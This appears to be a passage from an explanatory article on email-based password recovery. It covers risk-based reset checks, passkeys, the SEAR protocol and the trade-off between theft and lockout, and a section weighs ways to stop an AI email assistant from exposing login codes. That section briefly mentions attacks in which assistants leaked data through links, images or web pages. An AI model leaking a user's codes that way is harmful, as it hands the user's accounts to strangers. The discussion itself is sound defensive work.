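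Warnings work better if the owner has time to respond. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* describes a delay in Google's account recovery that the researchers tested between October 2021 and March 2022. If a user had a phone as a second factor but couldn't open the account's own mailbox, Google let them register a new email address. It waited 48 hours before sending a reset message to that address and meanwhile notified the owner, who could stop the recovery. Google offered this only in a browser the user had used before.

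A two-day wait is tolerable for a rare change, such as removing a second factor, but would be a poor response to a forgotten password, because the user may need the account that afternoon. A delay also doesn't protect the account if the owner never sees the warnings.

### Adjusting the reset to the risk

A service can apply stricter checks only to suspicious reset requests. An emailed token may be enough if the browser and internet address fit the account's history. Otherwise, the service can ask for more proof or refuse the reset.

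*Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* reports tests of this at five companies already known to run such checks at login. At Google, the researchers used four accounts, familiar and unfamiliar browsers, and different internet addresses. At LinkedIn, Amazon, Dropbox and the games shop GOG, they first logged in to each new test account more than 20 times over about six weeks to build a normal history. In January 2023 they tried to recover each account twice, once from the usual browser and once through the anonymity network Tor.

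They ranked the extra checks by how hard each would be for an attacker to get past. The last column below applies their ranking to someone who controls only the mailbox:

| Level | Extra check for a risky request | Found at | Effect on someone with only the mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A second factor the user set up earlier | Google | Stops them |
| 2 | Background knowledge, such as an old password | Google | Slows them down, unless the answer is in old mail |
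| 1 | A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs | LinkedIn, Amazon | They solve the puzzle and carry on |
| 0 | None | Dropbox, GOG | None |

LinkedIn showed a CAPTCHA puzzle for every suspicious request, and some requests needed up to five rounds. Amazon's behaviour was inconsistent. GOG required everyone to solve a CAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA makes it harder to attack thousands of accounts automatically, but it hardly hinders an attacker who has picked one victim.

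Even Google's background question, which asked for an old password, was weaker than it looked, because the researchers could skip it and the recovery continued in the same way. The second factor made a much bigger difference. When an account had a phone as its second factor, recovering it from an unfamiliar browser required both the phone and the account's own mailbox.

Risk scoring is hardest on owners whose circumstances have changed. After a failed attempt, Google suggested trying again from a familiar device and Wi-Fi network, such as the network at home or work, but someone whose bag was stolen abroad has neither. The result of a recovery attempt could also change from one day to the next, even with the same account, browser and internet address, so an owner can't be sure that a recovery method will work.

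Like the checks at login, these do little to stop a person or an AI assistant using the owner's browser. The tests are more than three years old, and any of the five companies may have changed its rules since.

### Passkeys

Passkeys are now common. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that promotes them, estimated in May 2026 that five billion were in use. By October its estimate had risen to seven billion, according to Eurasia Review's *The World Is Going Passwordless*.

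People don't necessarily log in with the passkeys they have. Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds* reports that, across 15 consumer services, an estimated 38% of active accounts had a passkey, and passkeys made up an average of 36% of successful logins, up from 26% a year earlier. Companies that contribute to a passkey index are probably keener on passkeys than most. Dashlane, which makes a password manager, found lower shares at several large sites: 28% of logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*.

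A passkey protects well against fake login pages because the device signs a challenge tied to the real site, and a fake site can't reuse the signature. All eight index participants that measured phishing reported fewer successful attacks after introducing passkeys.

But a passkey does little against someone in the mailbox if the site still resets passwords by email. Let K be a passkey and X access to the account. A site that accepts either a passkey or a password has the rule

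X ⇐ K ∨ P

If an emailed token is enough to set a new password, P ⇐ E, and so

X ⇐ K ∨ E

Adding a passkey gives the owner a safer way to log in, but an intruder can still use the password. Removing the password may not help either. If the site emails a link for registering a new passkey to anyone who has lost theirs, control of the mailbox is again enough to get into the account.

Saxe argues that recovery must be at least as secure as the normal login, or people will use it instead. He did this himself on the website where his family managed its shares, because he could never remember the password. Each year he recovered the account with his mother-in-law's maiden name and his wife's date of birth, downloaded the tax forms and logged out. The site never made him set a new password, and it never notified the account holder.

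The FIDO Alliance's Diego Zavala advises companies preparing for passwordless logins to remove weak fallbacks. According to Biometric Update, nine of the 13 companies that answered the question plan to offer passwordless accounts within a year. How well those accounts resist someone with access to a customer's email will depend on what the companies do when a customer loses a phone.

Synced passkeys make that problem less common, because a user who buys a new phone can get the passkeys back from Apple, Google or a password manager without asking each site for help. The account that stores the passkeys then matters as much as a mailbox, and so does its recovery procedure. These procedures differ between companies, so Saxe says each needs its own security assessment.

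### Extra protection for reset messages

A mail provider could guard reset messages more closely than the rest of the mailbox. Li and colleagues designed a way to do this called Secure Email Account Recovery, or SEAR:

1. The service adds a header to its reset message that marks it as one. It also signs the message with DKIM, a standard that lets a mail provider check which domain sent a message and whether anyone has altered it.
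2. The mail provider checks the signature, takes the token out of the message and stores it. It puts a link to its own website in the message instead.
3. The user opens the message and follows the link.
4. The mail provider asks for a second factor, such as a texted code, and then shows the token.
5. The user returns the token to the service as usual.

With SEAR, an intruder who has only the mailbox password finds a message with no token. A forgotten forwarding rule would presumably pass on only the provider's link, and an AI assistant reading the mailbox would see only that link. SEAR would not help with a lapsed domain, because the new holder chooses the mail server, or with a recycled address, because the new owner could register their own phone as the second factor.

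The extra step would rarely bother anyone. In seven of the researchers' own mailboxes, reset messages made up about 0.3% to 0.5% of the mail. Users also wouldn't have to give their phone number to every website, because only the mail provider needs it.

Li and colleagues first tested the design with AVISPA, a program that searches security protocols for ways to leak a secret. They assumed that the intruder knew the mailbox password but not the second factor, and AVISPA found no leak. This test is useful for finding mistakes in the exchange of messages, but the result is not surprising, since the design requires the second factor to reach the token.

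The researchers then modified Postfix, a widely used mail server, and sent it 10,000 reset messages. These took an average of 8.1% more processor time than 10,000 ordinary messages on an unmodified server. The extra work would be tiny across all mail, because so few messages are resets. They did not build the page that asks for the second factor, since they considered that technology mature. Their tests are good evidence that mail servers could handle SEAR without much extra processing. The tests provide little evidence about how many users would get stuck at the extra step because they had lost their phone.

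Fraudsters could also misuse the label. If users learn that the mail provider puts real reset messages behind an extra check, they may trust any message they find there. Li and colleagues rely on DKIM to stop impostors, but DKIM only confirms which domain sent a message, and a fraudster can sign mail from a domain they own. The provider would probably also need a list of senders allowed to use the label.

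SEAR works only if both the service and the mail provider take part. Otherwise, the message arrives as it does today. This lets companies adopt it one at a time without breaking anything, but the first adopters would get very little protection.

### Limiting what an assistant can do with a code

The owner of a mailbox may want an assistant to read most of their mail without being able to use the codes in it. Many messages contain both information the assistant needs and a code. Suppose an airline writes that a flight now leaves at 14:20 instead of 16:05, and includes a six-digit code for logging in to change the booking. The owner wants the assistant to know the new time but has no reason to give it the code.

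A filter in the mail provider's system or in the assistant's connector could **withhold login and reset messages** from the AI model. But if an airline sends a login code and a new departure time in the same message, hiding the whole message may lead the assistant to tell the owner the old time. Removing only the code would leave the new time visible, but the filter would have to recognise the code correctly. A booking reference can look like a login code, and a reset link can look like any other link. A missed code could expose an account, and removing harmless text by mistake makes the assistant less useful.

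A label from the sender, as in SEAR, would remove some of the guesswork. But the SEAR prototype replaces the entire body of a labelled message with a link, so it would hide the flight time too. Airlines and other services could avoid this by sending codes in separate messages. A filter in the connector would also have no effect on an assistant that uses a browser logged in to the mailbox, because the assistant sees the same page as the owner.

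Another option is to give the assistant **read-only access to the mail and no internet connection**. Fowler describes a set-up like this that he heard about from someone else. The assistant writes draft replies and suggested actions in a text file for a person to review. The file is plain text so that nobody can hide instructions in its formatting. Cutting the internet connection removes the assistant's ability to send information out, which is one part of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

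In the airline example, the assistant reads the flight time and the code but can't send either to a stranger. It could still include the code in a draft reply, and the owner might send it without noticing. Fowler accepts that some risk remains and that such an assistant is far less capable than one with full access. For example, it can't look up an earlier train to the airport or rebook the taxi.

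**Human approval of every outgoing message** leaves the assistant more useful. The owner sees each message before it goes out and can stop one that sends a code to an unknown address. But the owner can also miss a code. For example, the owner asks the assistant to forward the new flight time from the airline's message to a colleague, and the assistant forwards the entire message, including the code. The owner approves it because the recipient and subject are correct. Sending the code to this colleague is probably harmless, but a busy person could approve a more dangerous message in the same way.

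Approval also protects only the channels that require it. In several of the attacks on email assistants, the data left through a link, an image or a web page. An effective approval rule would have to cover these too, but the owner might then see so many requests that they stop reading them.

The owner can give the assistant a **separate mailbox** and forward only the messages they want help with, or copy the assistant in on a conversation. Reset messages still go to the main mailbox, which the assistant can't read. This blocks the attack earlier than approval does, and it doesn't depend on the assistant behaving well. An owner who forwards the airline's message by hand can delete the code first, but a rule that forwards all mail from the airline will forward the code too.

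An assistant with a separate mailbox can't search the user's old mail, which is much of what people want an assistant for. The separate mailbox also becomes a recovery address for any new accounts the assistant opens with it.

| Measure | Does the assistant learn the flight time? | How could a stranger still get the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the whole message | No | Through an assistant that also has a logged-in browser |
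| Remove only the code | Yes | The filter misses it |
| Read-only, with no outside connection | Yes | The owner sends a draft that contains it |
| Approve every outgoing message | Yes | The owner approves too quickly, or it leaves by another route |
| Separate mailbox | Only if the owner forwards the message | The owner or a rule forwards the code too |

The owner could instead give the assistant the everyday mailbox and move important accounts to a mailbox it can't read. This works well for a bank but less well for the airline, because the assistant would no longer see flight changes. Many sites also use the email address as the username, so the owner would have to change the username on each of those accounts.

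None of these measures changes what the service accepts as proof. If the airline also asks for a second factor from outside the mailbox, a leaked code is not enough to get into the account.

### What mailbox owners can do

Account owners can't choose how a service handles resets, but they can make their mailbox harder to break into. A passkey or physical security key is probably most valuable on the mailbox, since it also protects every account that can be reset through it.

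Cloudflare's chief executive lost control of his email in 2012. In July 2022, three of the company's employees typed their passwords into a fake login page, Eurasia Review reports. The attacker tried the passwords on the real system but could not log in, because Cloudflare also required a physical security key.

A strong login doesn't remove access that already exists. The owner has to check for old forwarding rules, connected apps and devices that are still logged in. The owner also has to check the recovery settings, because a mailbox with a security key may still allow a reset through a message sent to an old, badly protected mailbox.

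A separate recovery address, used for nothing else, deals with part of this problem. It should have its own second factor, and the main mailbox should not be able to reset it. Otherwise, each account could be used to take over the other. The owner has to open the recovery mailbox now and then, since some providers eventually give unused addresses to other people. A rarely used mailbox and its password are also easy to forget.

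Recovery codes saved on paper remove the need for a second mailbox. An intruder can't reach them through a reset chain, but a flatmate might find them, or a fire could destroy them. Saxe also warns against keeping recovery codes in the same password manager as the password, because the owner could then lose both at once.

In Büttner and Gruschka's January 2023 survey, 64 of 94 Google users (68%) had a second factor turned on. That share is about ten times the 2015 estimate, but the sample was small and recruited online, and Google had begun turning on second factors automatically in 2021. Only eight of the 94 users had backup codes and two had a security key, while 76 had a recovery email address.

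None of the 94 accounts received the top security rating, which required a security key and no recovery method at all. This is partly because the researchers treated every recovery mailbox as weak, but it also shows the problem with judging an account by security alone, since an account with the top rating would be one of the easiest to get locked out of.

### The case for keeping email recovery

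Users get locked out of their accounts far more often than they are hijacked. Rao and colleagues reported that four in five users had recently forgotten a credential. Google's hijacking figures for 2012 and 2013 work out to roughly one user in 300 a year. These figures come from different groups more than ten years apart, and a hijacking usually does more harm than a forgotten password, but the gap is so large that a measure that stops a few intruders and permanently locks out many owners could easily do more harm than good.

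Büttner and Gruschka measured how close people were to being locked out. They asked where each person kept each credential, such as in their memory, on a phone or on paper, and worked out which combinations would open the account. For example, an account might open with

(Memory ∧ Tablet) ∨ Phone

This person can lose the tablet or forget the password and still get in with the phone. If they lose both devices, they are locked out.

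Ten of the 94 Google accounts and 17 of the 91 Apple accounts depended on a single item, which in 26 of these 27 cases was the person's main phone. About one person in seven could therefore have lost an account by losing or breaking a phone. Most of the others could have lost any one item and still had access to their account.

Saxe describes the alternatives to email as a trade-off between privacy, security and continued access. His bank can restore his account if he visits a branch with an identity document, which is secure and fairly easy but requires the bank to know who he is. Reddit, a discussion site, doesn't need to know who he is, but if he loses his password, second factor and backup codes, he loses the account for good. Checking identity documents online would let more people recover their accounts, but many don't want to send a passport to a website. When the US tax authority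 used a company to check identities this way in 2022, there was a significant backlash.

An emailed token reveals nothing new about the user and costs almost nothing to send. It also usually works after someone loses their phone, because they can open their mail on another device. These are good reasons to keep email as part of account recovery, but a service can also require another check.

To illustrate the difference, suppose that over a year a thief has a 1% chance of getting any particular credential, the owner has a 5% chance of losing it, and each theft or loss is independent of the others. These percentages are invented.

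| What opens the account | Chance that a thief can get in | Chance that the owner is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| One credential | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two credentials | 2% | 0.25% |
| Both of two credentials | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three credentials | 0.03% | 0.7% |

An ordinary emailed reset resembles the second row, because either the password or the mailbox is enough to get in. Owners rarely get locked out, but a thief has two ways in. Two-factor authentication with no recovery resembles the third row. It is very secure, but it nearly doubles the risk of a lockout compared with a single credential. Requiring any two of three credentials lowers the risks of both theft and lockout compared with relying on one. The recovery procedures that Rao and colleagues and NIST recommend for well-protected accounts are similar, and email can be one of the three credentials.

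The benefit depends on keeping the mail app, the text messages and the authenticator apart. If all three are on one phone, a thief who unlocks it has all of them, and an owner who loses or breaks it may lose access to all of them. At least one method should be somewhere else, such as a printed code at home or a security key in a drawer.

For an account with little in it, such as one at a recipe site, the extra steps are probably not worth the trouble, and an emailed token alone is a reasonable choice. But an account that its owner uses to log in to or recover other accounts needs the stronger rule, however little it contains.
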